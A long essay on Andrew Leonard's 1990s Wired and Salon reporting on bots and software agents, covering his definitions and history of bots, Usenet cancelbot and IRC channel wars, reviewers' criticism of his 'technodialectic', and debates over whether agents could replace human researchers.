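# Andrew Leonard's 1990s reporting on bots and software agents for Wired and Salon

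## What Leonard meant by a bot

Andrew Leonard (born 1962) is an American journalist who reported on bots, programs that act online without constant human direction, in the second half of the 1990s. According to Wikipedia's *Andrew Leonard*, he wrote for the online magazine Salon from 1995 to 2014 and also contributed to the technology magazine Wired. Wired ran his feature "Bots Are Hot!" in 1996. HardWired, the magazine's book-publishing arm, released his book *Bots: The Origin of New Species* in September 1997. The New York Times described it as a "playful social history" of the network.

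Later accounts of the feature are thin and second-hand. Writer Response Theory's *Bots, Demons & Dolls* (2005), a blog essay about the book, mentions the feature as a Wired article that came out before the book. Publishers Weekly's *Bots the Origin of New Species* (1996), a notice oddly dated online some nine months before the book's publication, traces the book to a Wired article but gives no title. Neither quotes the article. The two almost certainly mean the same one, so the book probably grew out of the feature. The book is the better source for Leonard's definition and history of bots, and it is what his critics answered.

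"Bot" is short for "robot". The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, notes under *bot* that people called all such programs "robots" when the terms first appeared in the early 1990s. In *What's An Agent, Anyway*, Foner (1993) still wrote the word with a leading apostrophe and explained it as slang. Leonard defined a bot as "a software version of a mechanical robot", according to the publisher's blurb on LibraryThing's page for *Bots*. He added that bots hold conversations, stand in for people or carry out particular tasks.

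That is more an analogy than a definition. In *Review:Bots*, a review for the technology site Slashdot in April 1999, Stern condensed the book's usage into a working definition: "any long-lived software process which runs with little or no human input". By this definition, a bot must run for a long time with little supervision, but it doesn't have to be intelligent, hold a conversation or even use a network.

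### Where bots lived

Most of Leonard's bots operated in four places. One was Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups that predates the Web. Its messages pass from server to server, and each server keeps its own copy. Bots there policed the traffic. Kirkus Reviews (1997) highlighted two of Leonard's cases: a program that moderated soc.culture.russian, a group once cluttered with offensive and irrelevant posts, and the mass deletion in 1996 of messages concerning minorities, chiefly Jews and Asians. A cancelbot, a program that automatically sends messages deleting other people's posts, carried out the mass deletion.

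Internet Relay Chat, or IRC, carries live typed conversation in separate channels. A bot on IRC has a name and can send messages, much as a user can. The Jargon File lists NickServ, which was meant to stop people from taking nicknames that others had claimed, and MsgServ, which held a message until its recipient signed on. It also lists KissServ, an "annoybot" that only sent cute messages. The bot-maker Kazemi (2019) writes in *The bot scare* that such programs were common by 1991, with some reciting Monty Python and others looking up words or running simple games.

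MUDs are text-based virtual worlds that many people share at once. A player reads a description of a room, talks to whoever else is there, and types a direction to leave. MOOs are a kind of MUD in which users can also program new objects and characters. The text format greatly helped bots in both worlds, because human players also appeared only as lines of text. It also meant that a careless programmer's bots could fill a world with noise, as the singing Barney bots in Leonard's first chapter did to one MOO in 1993.

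On the Web, the typical bot was the crawler or spider, a program that downloads a page, follows its links and indexes what it finds for a search engine. Crawlers did not converse with people, but Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) point out in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* that a badly written one could still do damage by requesting so many pages that it overwhelmed a server. Site owners could partly address this with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

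### From Socrates to Julia

Leonard traced the ancestry of these programs back to ancient Greece. The blog essay at Writer Response Theory follows this ancestry with quotations and page numbers, although its author had not yet finished the book. "Socrates had a bot," Leonard wrote, meaning the philosopher's daemon, a spirit that Socrates credited with giving him insight. Leonard was interested that such a go-between need be neither good nor wicked, and can shift from one to the other as the public mood changes. At Socrates' trial, the daemon took on the darker meaning.

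The next ancestor, also imaginary, is the demon in a thought experiment by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell. The demon operates a tiny gate in a wall that divides a box of gas, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One side grows hot and the other cold without anyone doing work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Leonard treated the demon as wishful thinking, a dream of little helpers who do our bidding in defiance of space and time.

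Oliver Selfridge brought the demons into computing with Pandemonium, a design he proposed in 1958. In it, many small demons call out to a master demon, which makes the decision. The historian Daniel Crevier compared this to Milton's capital of Hell. Leonard looked for the source of the computing term in Pandemonium, as PAAAAAR (1987) had done earlier in *Source of "daemon"*, a message posted to a Usenet group about the Unix operating system. The message traced "demon" to Selfridge and asked whether the spelling with an "a" came from Plato.

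Leonard dated the first real bot to 1963. According to *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011), MIT at the time ran its large IBM computers in batches. Users submitted jobs on punched cards, and each job in turn had the entire computer to itself. Fernando Corbató and his colleagues wrote a supervisor program that stayed in memory and switched the computer among several people at separate terminals. They had a version for four terminals working in November 1961 and opened the service to MIT users in the summer of 1963. By then, users' files were stored together on a disk that needed backing up.

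Corbató's group wanted to handle such chores without what Leonard called "constant human supervision". Their program repeatedly checked the stored files for changes since its last pass and backed up the changed files on tape. It ran without a user starting it and produced no final result. They named it a daemon, and programmers still use the word for any program that runs in the background this way.

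Leonard called this daemon the "ur-bot", the form from which every later bot descends, and admitted that many programmers would scoff. His case is stronger than that admission suggests. A batch machine could not run such a program, because the current job took up the whole machine. Time-sharing let software at MIT work alongside people who had no dealings with it, as crawlers and cancelbots also do. His claim of descent is weaker. He argued that the daemon influenced generations of MIT graduates who went on to write game bots and chatterbots, which makes it only an example they had seen.

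Even the name owes little to Socrates. According to Leonard, Corbató wanted to call the program Demon, after Maxwell's demon, but a colleague, Michael Bailey, suggested Socrates' daemon instead. In a later reply to a trivia columnist, which appears in *The Origin of the word Daemon* (2002), Corbató credited Maxwell, mentioned his own training in physics, and left Socrates out. Both accounts can be true if Bailey supplied only the spelling.

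Eliza, the next program on the tree, held conversations rather than doing chores. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT in 1966 to imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, the kind who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords and answered with a stock phrase attached to one of them, often reusing some of the patient's own words. Brown and Duguid print a sample in *The Social Life of Information*. The patient types that he needs some help, and Eliza asks what it would mean to him if he got some help. He mentions his mother, and Eliza asks about his family. The program needs no information about what a mother is to produce this reply. *IntelligentWeb Agent for Search Engines* (2013) still described many chatterbots, programs that hold a typed conversation, as scanning for keywords and pulling the best-matching reply from a database.

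Leonard called Eliza "Bot erectus" and the first program to impersonate a human being successfully. He then discussed Parry, Kenneth Colby's imitation of a person with paranoid schizophrenia, which *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) dates to 1972. Both programmers chose characters that helped hide how little the programs could follow, since a therapist may answer everything with a question and a suspicious patient may change the subject.

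Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote Julia for TinyMUD, a virtual world that James Aspnes had created in 1989. Leonard thought it "a giant step forward for botkind", partly because it talked better than its predecessors and partly because it was useful. Foner, who studied Julia at length, describes how it worked. The program ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected to the MUD as a human player would. It spent most of its time wandering from room to room and mapping the connections, so it already had the route when somebody asked for directions. It also gave pennies to players who needed money to build things and carried messages to people who were offline. At one point it held 144 messages for 98 players.

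Julia's conversation was good enough to mislead some players. In July 1992 a player whom Foner calls Barry courted the program for nearly two weeks, repeatedly asking how it could type so fast. Another player, Lara, at first took Julia for a dull human fixated on hockey and avoided it. Experienced players could identify bots more quickly by checking who had been logged in longest, a position known as the "'bot spot", because bots usually reconnected first after a crash.

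Writer Response Theory criticizes this history for leaving out Alicebot, which Richard Wallace wrote in 1995 and which hundreds of people used to make their own bots. The labels are also retrospective. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) credits Mauldin with coining "chatbot" in 1994, 28 years after Eliza. Leonard himself called the bot family tree "a confused and contradictory plant". Much of the confusion comes from combining two things, unattended work and the imitation of people. The 1963 daemon worked unattended, and Eliza imitated a person. Julia did both, which is why it looks so much more like a bot than either.

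### The Wumpus problem

Stern thought that Leonard had stretched the word "bot" to fill a book, using a definition so wide that almost anything qualified, even the dancing paperclip in Microsoft Word. Stern found the definition most strained when Leonard applied it to older programs such as Eliza and "early backup software". Of these, Stern objected most to the Wumpus, the monster in a 1970s text game called Hunt the Wumpus, and said that calling it a bot was "about as ludicrous an argument as you could imagine". In the game, the player wanders through a network of caves and can shoot arrows into the neighbouring ones. The Wumpus moves at random each time the player moves, and a player who blunders into it loses.

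Stern had a further objection, and I think it is the more damaging one for Leonard's history.

Leonard's definition of a bot includes background daemons, and any modern operating system is full of them. Most are too boring to write about, so he wrote about the visible bots that resemble people. He therefore drew his lessons from a small and unrepresentative part of the class he had defined.

Leonard answered in the discussion below the review. He called Stern's comments on the semantics "well taken" and said the question was the hardest thing to work out in the book, where he had been open about the difficulty, particularly over the Wumpus. He had written to Eric Raymond, the editor of the Jargon File, to ask whether the monster could count as a bot, and Raymond had flamed him for his idiocy. The Jargon File's entry would exclude the Wumpus, because it covers computer-controlled players that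 have a human player's weapons and abilities, as opposed to "ordinary monsters".

Other readers took Leonard's side. One, who had written bots for a living, replied that of course the Wumpus was a bot, and so was Eliza, because the word describes a "design philosophy" in which the programmer wants the program to act like an independent being, however simple its behaviour. Another thought autonomy was central but could not define it. If autonomy means acting only on inputs and one's current state, a web server has it too.

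The word "autonomous" adds almost nothing if it means only that nobody chooses the program's next step, because the Wumpus and a shuffled deck of cards would both qualify. Franklin and Graesser (1996) offer a stricter test in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program*. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it senses later. A thermostat passes, which they accept. A payroll program fails because it runs once and stops, and because its output does not normally affect its later input.

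The Wumpus, at least as Stern describes it, also fails, so Stern was right about it. It moves without regard to where the player is and has no goal that a move could serve. But Stern was probably wrong about the backup daemon, which does fairly well. It checks the files, copies the changed ones, and has a different set to look for on its next pass. Franklin and Graesser's own examples include Sumpy, a program that operates in a Unix file system, and they count the part of Sumpy that backs up files as an agent in its own right.

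Eliza is harder to classify. Foner wanted an agent, a program to which a person can delegate a task, to have some independence from its user but also a real exchange with them. He did not count Eliza as an agent because it has no autonomy and no useful job. He also excluded the garbage collector in the Lisp programming language, which clears out unused memory automatically but has no dialogue with anyone. The 1963 daemon would presumably fail his test for the same reason. Foner was defining agents, not bots, so this does not refute Leonard, but it shows that Leonard's two founding programs have very little in common.

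Brown and Duguid distrust the vocabulary used to describe these programs. They observe that many accounts simply credit programs with "autonomy" and "decision-making powers", which makes the gap between software and people look narrower than it is. The same complaint could be made about Leonard's habit of giving bots a species name and a family tree.

Later writers have narrowed the term in different ways. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) defines a bot as a program that is persistent, autonomous and reactive, and the last condition excludes a monster that ignores its surroundings. Kazemi uses the word only for a computer that tries to talk to humans through a channel designed for humans to talk to each other. He too begins the history of bots with Corbató's daemon, although his definition would exclude it.

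Gorwa and Guilbeault see the breadth of Leonard's "bot kingdom" as an early example of a confusion that still causes problems. They argue that crawlers, chatterbots and the characters in MUDs work differently, and that a claim about one kind is easily mistaken for a claim about another. Their example is the widely repeated estimate that bots generate more than half of all web traffic. Writers on political manipulation cite it to show the scale of the problem, but most of those bots are crawlers and scrapers, which do not converse with people.

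## How bots fought, and the argument of the 1997 book

Leonard ties together the varied programs in his book with an argument that conflict made bots better. One programmer writes a harmful bot, another writes a bot to stop it, and both keep rewriting their bots to get past each other. Leonard called this cycle the technodialectic and named his last chapter after it.

Stern gives the titles of all eight chapters. The first, "A Plague of Barneys", is about trouble in a MOO. The second is "Daemons and Darwin", and the third, "One Big Turing Test", covers the failure of artificial intelligence research in the 1980s. The fourth, "The Bot Way of Being", includes the disputed Wumpus. The last four titles are about fighting: "War", "Raising the Stakes", "On the Brink" and "The Technodialectic".

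The chapter on AI adds force to Leonard's argument by describing how companies rushed to adopt expert systems, whose makers promised to pack the knowledge of hundreds of specialists into a program. Most of these systems needed more human labour than they replaced. Funding dried up, and researchers found that the words "artificial intelligence" in a grant application "guaranteed the kiss of death". If well-funded laboratories had failed to design capable software, it would be remarkable for squabbles among students and system administrators to produce it.

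### The Barney problem

Point MOOt was a text-based virtual city. In 1993, bots named after Barney, the purple dinosaur from American children's television, swamped it by singing his "I love you" song. Stern blames sloppy programming but does not say who wrote the bots or how the players got rid of them.

A singing bot can disable a MOO because everyone in a room reads the same scrolling text. Each line from the bot pushes the human conversation further up the screen, and a bot can produce lines much faster than people can type. Mowbray (2002), in *Ethics for Bots*, describes a worse case in a Brazilian MOO. One bot always answered a question containing a certain word with a phrase containing a second word. A user built another bot that responded to the second word by asking the first bot that question. The exchange began when a person used one of the two words, and the number of messages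 grew with every round until people could no longer use the room. If each answer drew two questions, the tenth round alone would have produced 1,024 questions.

That user wanted to cause trouble, but Mowbray points out that two programmers could build such a loop by accident. A simple remedy is to program a bot to keep quiet when the room is already noisy, or to give it a "gag" command that lets any user hide its messages.

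In Little Italy, another MOO that Mowbray studied, bots damaged the economy even though they worked perfectly and nobody was attacking it. Players could earn virtual money in a factory, and some wrote bots to do the job 24 hours a day. The bots' wages increased the money supply so much that hyperinflation set in, the currency collapsed and players went back to barter.

### Cancelbots

Every Usenet server keeps its own copy of a post, so a request to delete one has to travel from server to server like any other message. According to *Cancel Messages* (Skirvin, 1999), a guide for Usenet users and administrators, a cancel message is an ordinary post with one extra line at the top, containing the word "cancel" followed by the identification number of the post to delete. Any server that accepts cancels then deletes that post.

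Servers had no reliable way to check who had sent a cancel request, so anyone could cancel someone else's post by putting the original author's address on the sender line. Even respectable cancellers did this. Skirvin prints a June 1997 cancel request from Chris Lewis, the most prominent remover of spam on Usenet, with the advertiser's address on the sender line.

Lewis followed conventions that separated him from a vandal. He gave his own address on another line so that people could complain to him. He built the cancel's identification number from the original post's number so that a post was cancelled only once. He also added a fictitious server name, "cyberspam", to the list of servers the message had passed through, which let administrators who disliked such cancels set their machines to refuse any message with that name.

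Cancellers also agreed on a threshold for cancelling messages regardless of content. For each copy of a message, they took the square root of the number of newsgroups it appeared in, then added up the results. They considered a message cancellable if the total reached 20, which could mean 20 separate copies posted to one group each or a single copy posted to 400 groups at once. Following all these rules was voluntary.

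The first famous cancelbot did its damage by accident. Richard Depew, a microbiology professor in Ohio, disliked anonymous posts in the science newsgroups and wrote a program called ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation) to cancel them automatically. According to the Jargon File's entry *ARMM*, it ran out of control on the night of March 30, 1993 and posted more than 200 messages to news.admin.policy, a group for people who ran Usenet servers.

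ARMM scanned incoming posts for signs of anonymity and sent a control message whenever it found them. The control message was also a Usenet post, so it came back to ARMM with the other incoming posts. A bug made ARMM treat its own message as another anonymous post and answer it, then answer the answer. Each new message also added text to the subject line and identification number of the one before, until the headers alone filled several screens. If each message added about the same amount of text, the total volume grew roughly with the square of the number of messages. The flood crashed at least one mail system.

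Skirvin blames the incident on a spelling error and says it went on for several hours before the program was shut off. *War of the Cancelbots!*, a mid-1990s article by the lawyer Goldman, adds that ARMM cancelled one anonymous post in the 12 hours it ran. Other users flooded Depew with e-mail and set up a newsgroup to mock him, alt.fan.dick-depew. Skirvin thinks it was worse when someone misconfigured a cancelbot and it cancelled everything from netcom.com, a large internet provider.

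How We Get To Next's *How Bots Were Born From Spam* credits the idea of the cancelbot to Arnt Gulbrandsen, who responded to a mass advertisement by two lawyers in 1994, but Depew's program was a year older. The article also reports that when the lawyers advertised again two months later, the advertisements and the cancels together crashed many Usenet servers.

Deliberate attacks soon followed, and these look much more like Leonard's cycle. In December 1994 an unknown person calling himself CrackerBuster cancelled every message in two newsgroups and then flooded both with thousands of his own. Lewis did much of the cleanup and realized afterward that he had written a fully working cancelbot in the process. After another programmer, Jonathan Kamens, gave him better detection software, Lewis began using the cancelbot against spam, and it became one of Usenet's main defences.

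Kevin Lipsitz, a spammer, then cancelled posts that complained about his advertising. Lewis responded with Dave the Resurrector, a bot that reposted whatever unauthorized people had cancelled in the anti-abuse groups. This could easily have produced another ARMM, with one program cancelling and the other reposting without end. Skirvin writes that Lewis limited Dave to about 30 reposts per run, made it ignore posts more than four days old, and could mark a repost so that the site responsible for the cancel would not receive it. Because servers could not tell a real cancel from a forged one, Dave also restored many posts that their own authors had tried to delete.

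The largest attack of the period came in September 1996, when unknown people sent tens of thousands of cancels. Leonard used this attack as his example of a harmful cancelbot. The targets included computing groups and soc.culture.israel, where the attackers labelled their cancels with an anti-Jewish slur. A provider in Tulsa cut off one customer over some of the cancels, and Lewis reposted almost everything within days.

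The fight escalated when an anonymous programmer called HipCrime published NewsAgent, a program that anyone could run to cancel posts. It quickly became less effective because many sites had learned to filter such attacks. HipCrime then switched to a command that replaces an old post with a new one, and filled the new posts with random text. Other people cancelled the new posts and restored the originals.

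Goldman had foreseen much of this before the 1996 attack and before Leonard's book. He imagined a man whose enemy uses a cancelbot to cancel everything he posts, and who responds with a cancelbot aimed at the enemy's. The result, he wrote, would be "a constant spiral of escalating technologies". The technodialectic was a new name for this pattern. Goldman was also surprised that people had abused cancelbots so little, which he attributed to the restraint of Usenet's culture, but events in the following years contradicted that part of his article.

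### The channel wars

People on IRC fought over control of channels. The first person to enter an empty channel becomes its operator, with the power to throw others out. An IRC network consists of many servers that pass messages to one another, and when the link between two servers failed, the network split in two, which users called a netsplit. If this left a channel empty on one side, an attacker could enter it there, become operator, and still have that power when the two sides rejoined.

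Attackers could also exploit nicknames. If two people had the same nickname when the halves rejoined, the servers disconnected both of them. An attacker could therefore take an operator's nickname on the other side of a split and knock the operator off the network.

Many users kept control of their channels by running bots, which could stay connected day and night. Attackers used bots too. Publishers Weekly mentions bots that filled chat rooms with offensive or nonsensical messages, and says Leonard wrote of "botwars".

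The people who ran the servers tried to remove the causes. Stenberg, in *History of IRC (Internet Relay Chat)*, dates the first lasting breakaway network, Undernet, to October 1992, when a user called Wildthang set up a test network for developing bots. In June 1993 a programmer known as Run made Undernet's servers record when each channel began and when each user signed on, according to early programmers speaking at the network's tenth-birthday celebration, whose transcript is in Undernet's *Documents Project* (2021). When two halves of the network rejoined, the servers could compare these times to determine which claim was older, so a newcomer who had joined during the split gained nothing.

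This worked so well that users could no longer use the old tricks to regain a channel that had lost its operator, and according to Run, all the channels ended up without one. In 1995 Undernet therefore introduced X, an official bot that managed channels for their owners, and added a second, called W, in July. Stenberg describes the service as "more or less a global defense bot".

Run also limited flooding. After writing to about 20 different people or channels, a user could add only one new recipient every two minutes. Attackers responded by overloading the internet connections of users and servers instead of using IRC's own commands. "They can't attack you anymore via the IRC protocol," Run told the audience, taking the blame for the worse attacks that had replaced the old ones. By 2000, X, W and another service bot all ran at a single site, so an attack on that site could disable all three.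 In January 2001, huge floods of traffic forced 11 servers to leave the network.

This case fits the technodialectic best. Each defence closed off one method and pushed attackers toward the next, and the last steps came after Leonard had published. It also shows a limit to the idea that bots improve through conflict, because the attackers of 2001 needed only more traffic rather than a cleverer bot.

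Some users escaped the fighting by starting new networks. EFnet, the main network for most of the period, had begun this way in 1990. A Berkeley server called eris let anyone connect their own server, and people used this to knock others off IRC. Most administrators refused to stay connected to any part of the network that included eris. According to IRCnet's own history, the quarantine caused frequent netsplits for a few days before the two sides settled into separate networks. Channel operators tired of splits and takeovers on EFnet founded DALnet in 1994.

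The July 1996 split that produced IRCnet was partly over defences. The EFnet side wanted timestamps like Undernet's, while the mostly European servers on the other side preferred delays, which keep a nickname or channel out of use for a while after it disappears in a netsplit. Bots were also contentious. In February 1997 a member of a mailing list complained that administrators were getting tougher on bots and asked where they were still welcome. In *Re*, a reply on the list, Allen (1997) said that several internet providers had left EFnet after "political power plays" and started a network that allowed bots.

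Leonard seems to have reported these politics well. Stern had used EFnet for almost ten years but only learned from the book why one breakaway network, Alternet, had formed. A reader in the Slashdot discussion said the book covered parts of the IRC bot wars "not mentioned anywhere else".

### Accidents and enemies

The technodialectic requires an opponent who reacts. CrackerBuster, Lipsitz and the IRC attackers all meant to do harm, and when somebody blocked one method, they or their successors could look for another. The ARMM affair was caused by a bug, so it ended once Depew's program was off, and nobody had to design a countermeasure. If Stern is right about how the Barney bots were programmed, they belong with ARMM. Leonard's book therefore opens with a story that is a poor example of the technodialectic, its concluding theory.

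The 1996 cancelbots deleted the messages their operators wanted to delete, using a command that worked as its designers had intended. Kirkus Reviews, too, confused the two kinds of harm when it called these cancellations "technology gone horribly awry", a description that fits ARMM instead.

Other harm was a side effect of bots doing what their owners wanted. In a passage that *Internet Agent Etiquette* quotes, Leonard describes how search companies sent out faster and faster crawlers because "the speediest robot ensured the best search engine". The companies had little reason to care if their crawlers overloaded other people's servers, and the robots.txt rules offered only a "flimsy fabric" of protection. Similarly, the players who sent bots to the factory in Little Italy wanted the wages and gave no thought to the currency. A defensive bot would not have helped much in either case, because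 the owners' incentives caused the problem.

### Darwin and the reviewers

Leonard's subtitle, *The Origin of New Species*, invites a comparison with Darwin, and reviewers disagreed about whether the comparison was justified. Publishers Weekly praised him for capturing the "hyper-Darwinian nature of the Internet". Kirkus accepted what it took to be his main point, that a species can improve only through conflict, but thought he went too far in suggesting that bots might be a form of intelligence. Stern wrote that natural selection "clearly does not apply".

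One reader of Stern's review asked why a programmer's "fitness evaluator", a test that scores competing versions of a program so that the best can survive, should not count as natural. The reader added, "I've always wanted to be a natural force." The joke contains a serious argument, since it makes no obvious difference to the programs whether a person or the climate selects them, and Darwin himself began *On the Origin of Species* with selection by pigeon breeders.

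The argument works for selection but leaves out variation. In Darwin's theory, variations arise without regard to what the organism needs, and selection preserves the useful ones. Lewis, by contrast, looked at what Lipsitz was doing and wrote a program to undo it. Run studied how people stole channels and changed the servers accordingly. Inheritance is a better match, since programmers did pass code along. The founders of DALnet built on Undernet's server software, for example, and users of NewsAgent kept running old versions after its author had moved on. But the programmers did the learning, so an arms race between engineers is a better description than evolution.

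The claim that only conflict brings improvement is also too strong, given Leonard's own history. Mauldin's Julia, which Leonard greatly admired, had no enemy program to beat.

Christopher Lehmann-Haupt of The New York Times called the book "deceptively profound", according to Wikipedia. Stern gave it five out of ten and said bots had existed for too short a time to support anything but "the most banal conclusions". Stern's examples of such conclusions were that badly tested bots can talk to each other forever, that AI bots imitate people poorly, and that programmers build good bots to fight evil ones and both sides then keep reprogramming their bots.

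The lessons are banal when stated that briefly, but the details make them more useful by showing where a defence will fail. Knowing that attackers adapt would not have led Undernet to keep its service bots at separate sites, but studying closely how earlier attackers had moved from one weak point to the next might have. Stern apparently had second thoughts too. The writer of a comment below the review, evidently Stern, explains that readers had attacked an earlier review for being too generous and that this one "may have overcompensated", then tells everybody, in capital letters, to buy the book.

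## Whether software agents could replace human researchers

Most of the bots in Leonard's war stories deleted strangers' posts or took over their channels. In the same years, researchers and companies were promising software agents that would each work for one person, searching the web overnight, picking out the news their owner wanted and finding the best price for a bicycle. Leonard had doubts, and in the spring of 1997 he wrote about two small businesses that were betting against the idea.

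### The promise

Pattie Maes, a Belgian computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, was the main advocate of agents among researchers. *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, an August 1995 MIT News article, gives her definition of an agent as a process that can "operate autonomously to fulfill a set of tasks". People still had to start almost everything a computer did with a click or a menu choice, and she thought they would soon have too many tasks to start each one themselves. In a Wired interview the same year, excerpted in an Elon University collection of predictions, she said that agents were the only solution and that better interfaces would not be enough.

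Maes's group had working prototypes. Maxims monitored how a person handled e-mail and, after some training, suggested what to do with each new message. NewT gave a Usenet reader several agents, perhaps one for politics and another for sports, and each searched for articles similar to those the reader had already chosen. She admitted that agents were not very intelligent yet and that the useful ones had a single area of expertise.

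The group's best-known commercial product barely needed intelligence. Firefly, a company Maes co-founded in 1995, recommended music and films through collaborative filtering. Users rated what they had heard or seen, and the program suggested things liked by other users with similar ratings. In an interview with Edge, an online magazine, Maes explained the method with restaurants. She enjoys brains and kidneys, so the opinions of other people who like offal are more useful to her than the average diner's. The program can find those people without any information about food. According to strategy+business' *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs*, a profile from 2000, Microsoft bought Firefly for $40 million in 1998. The profile also describes a future in which a shopper sees a bicycle at Sears, sends out a bot to bargain with other retailers' bots, and approves the deal it finds.

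Maes said in 1995 that agents "will always make mistakes", in a remark that Elon University also reprints. Anyone who delegates a job gives up some accuracy, whether a person or a program does it. Her case for agents therefore depends on whether the time they save outweighs their mistakes, not on whether they match a careful human.

### Two businesses that used people

Leonard addressed this question in *The brain strikes again*, a Salon column published on May 10, 1997. The column describes answers.com and HumanSearch, which worked in much the same way. Users registered and submitted a question, and part-time researchers searched the internet and other reference works, then e-mailed an answer within 48 hours. Answers.com charged more for more detailed answers. HumanSearch was free and hoped to support itself through advertising.

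HumanSearch was tiny when Barmann (1996) profiled it for a Rhode Island newspaper in *URI students launch Web-searching service*. Clay Johnson, a sophomore at the University of Rhode Island, ran it from a dorm room with five unpaid partners, and they received 10 to 15 questions a day. Before identifying himself as a reporter, Barmann asked for the lyrics of "My Favorite Things" and the number of leopards left in the wild. He had the lyrics the next day. Two days after he asked about leopards, the students sent him to a conservation site that had a passage on the snow leopard but no figure for leopards.

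Johnson also told Leonard that he had tested a competitor, a search agent called Autonomy, by asking it to find everything on the web about HumanSearch. He said it returned the HumanSearch home page and "15 pages about the rebellion in Zaire". Leonard does not say that he saw the results or repeated the search, so the only source for the story is Johnson, whose business depended on agents performing badly. Leonard also seems to have confused the names when he called the product "AgentWare's AutoNomy". A launch notice in Tech Monitor shows that the company was Autonomy, and the name AgentWare came from its web address.

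The test was also a little unfair. Stanley explains in *Intelligent Searching Agents on the Web* that an Autonomy user typed a few sentences about a topic, let the agent search, and then accepted the relevant pages. The program used those choices to refine its next search. Its first search was therefore its weakest, and nothing in the column suggests that Johnson tried a second.

Still, people with nothing to sell had similar trouble. Stanley, who worked in the University of Leeds library, got sites that did not seem to match her topic, and found other users on a mailing list with the same complaint. Tegenbos and Nieuwenhuysen (1997), in *MY KINGDOM FOR AN AGENT?*, measured Autonomy's precision, the share of its results that were relevant, and its recall, the share of all relevant pages it found. In their test cases, Autonomy did worse on both measures than ordinary search indexes. They also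 thought it gave users too little feedback to control a search. Johnson's list had a precision of one in sixteen if only the home page was relevant.

These tests support Leonard's view that agents worked badly, but they compare an agent with search engines. Nobody in the column gave the same questions to an agent and to HumanSearch's students, and the students' leopard answer also missed the point. Leonard's conclusion that "the best intelligent agent money can buy is once again a human being" was reasonable but untested.

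The founders were more confident about the future of human researchers than the evidence justified. Clement Izzi, the chief executive of answers.com, conceded that agents would put him out of business once they succeeded, but he did not sound worried. Johnson said that agents would "never be as smart as humans". Leonard left the question open. He wrote that software was improving gradually and that "digital butlers" might one day free people from searching, but he thought it far from clear that programmers would ever eliminate all the bugs.

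Leonard went further and read the two services as a "declaration of surrender", an admission that the internet had failed to give everyone direct access to knowledge. Two start-ups are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. As he noted, people had been paying information brokers to look things up long before the web. A market for their help online shows that searching was hard, which few people disputed in 1997.

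### What an answer costs

Leonard's strongest argument was about money. He doubted that HumanSearch could stay free, because answering questions takes a lot of labour and people who are good at it "don't come cheap". If an answer takes half an hour, fifteen questions a day take seven and a half hours, which six students can manage between lectures. Fifteen thousand questions a day take 7,500 hours, or more than 900 people working full time, and at $10 an hour their wages come to $75,000 a day. A search engine also costs money to run, but each extra query adds very little to the cost.

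Later events supported his view. In March 2000, a former customer wrote in Techdirt's *Human Searches* that HumanSearch had been a good service but could not work out how to make money. When it began to charge, he decided the answers were not worth paying for, and the company seemed to have closed since. When Google started a paid answering service in 2002, Techdirt's *Google Answers* (2002) welcomed the return of human help but said it might not scale as well as an automated service. Google closed the service at the end of 2006.

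ChaCha, a later company, tried to make human answers cheap enough to give away. MIT Technology Review's *People-Powered Search* reports that ChaCha recruited 30,000 guides, mostly retirees, students and parents working at home, who could earn $5 to $10 an hour searching. Visitors searched an ordinary web index first. Even at those wages, half an hour of a guide's time would cost $2.50 to $5, which is a lot to recover from advertising on a single question.

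Maes had a way around this problem that Leonard did not consider. Before buying a Saab, she spent a month or two learning which websites had good reviews and what dealers paid for their cars. Almost everyone who buys a car repeats that work, and she wanted software to record what one buyer had learned and pass it to the next. Firefly already did this with people's tastes. Its recommendations relied on human judgement, but the company did not have to pay a person to make each one. HumanSearch's students, according to Leonard, researched each question when it arrived. The choice between people and software was therefore less stark than his column made it seem, since the most successful agents of the period reused human opinions.

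### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, also attacked agents, but for a different reason. In *Agents of Alienation*, he called the idea "both wrong and evil". He thought that people who hear that a program is smart defer to it more and begin to treat it as a person. They then limit themselves to what the program can represent, and it looks clever because "you make yourself dumb". He wrote that users of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, already contorted themselves to take simple notes and favoured tasks that happened to fit its database.

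In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter essay for Wired, Lanier compared this with credit ratings. People already arrange their lives to look good in crude financial databases, and he asked readers to imagine the same pressure on their choice of books, surgeons or blind dates.

Johnson's story shows how much Lanier's worry differs from Leonard's complaint. Johnson saw 15 pages about Zaire and knew at once that the search had failed, so his standards had not changed. Lanier's worry would apply if Johnson had started asking only the questions that Autonomy handled well and had been satisfied with the results. A better search program would resolve Leonard's complaint, but Lanier was infuriated by readers who thought he meant only that agents weren't good enough yet.

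His claim is hard to test for the same reason. If users grow happier with an agent, the software may have improved or the users may have come to expect less, and you can't tell which from their satisfaction alone. Some evidence supports a mild version of the claim. Stanley warned that Firefly users had to spend a long time rating music before the service was useful, and that Autonomy users might need to think hard about how to phrase a topic. But people also learned to phrase queries for search engines, which Lanier did not count as agents, and few would say that this made them stupid.

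Maes, who debated Lanier on the website HotWired, acknowledged some of the danger. She told Edge that people can lose a skill when they automate it, as happened with mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator. She did not mind getting worse at checking whether there was milk in the fridge. She was more concerned about news, because an agent that kept choosing more of what a reader liked could leave that reader with one type of story. Her group therefore built two versions of a personalized newspaper, one that showed only the articles the agent had selected and one that showed the whole paper with those articles highlighted.

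The highlighted version largely meets Lanier's objection. He wrote that he would be satisfied if people could see and edit what an agent did, but that it would then no longer be an agent, since agents differed from ordinary filters only in the user's mind. That is plausible for a newspaper but wrong for a program that spends its owner's money while the owner is asleep. Lanier was more convincing about such programs when he predicted that advertisers would study how agents chose products and tailor their offers to attract them, which would extend Leonard's technodialectic to shopping.

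### Agents in late 2026

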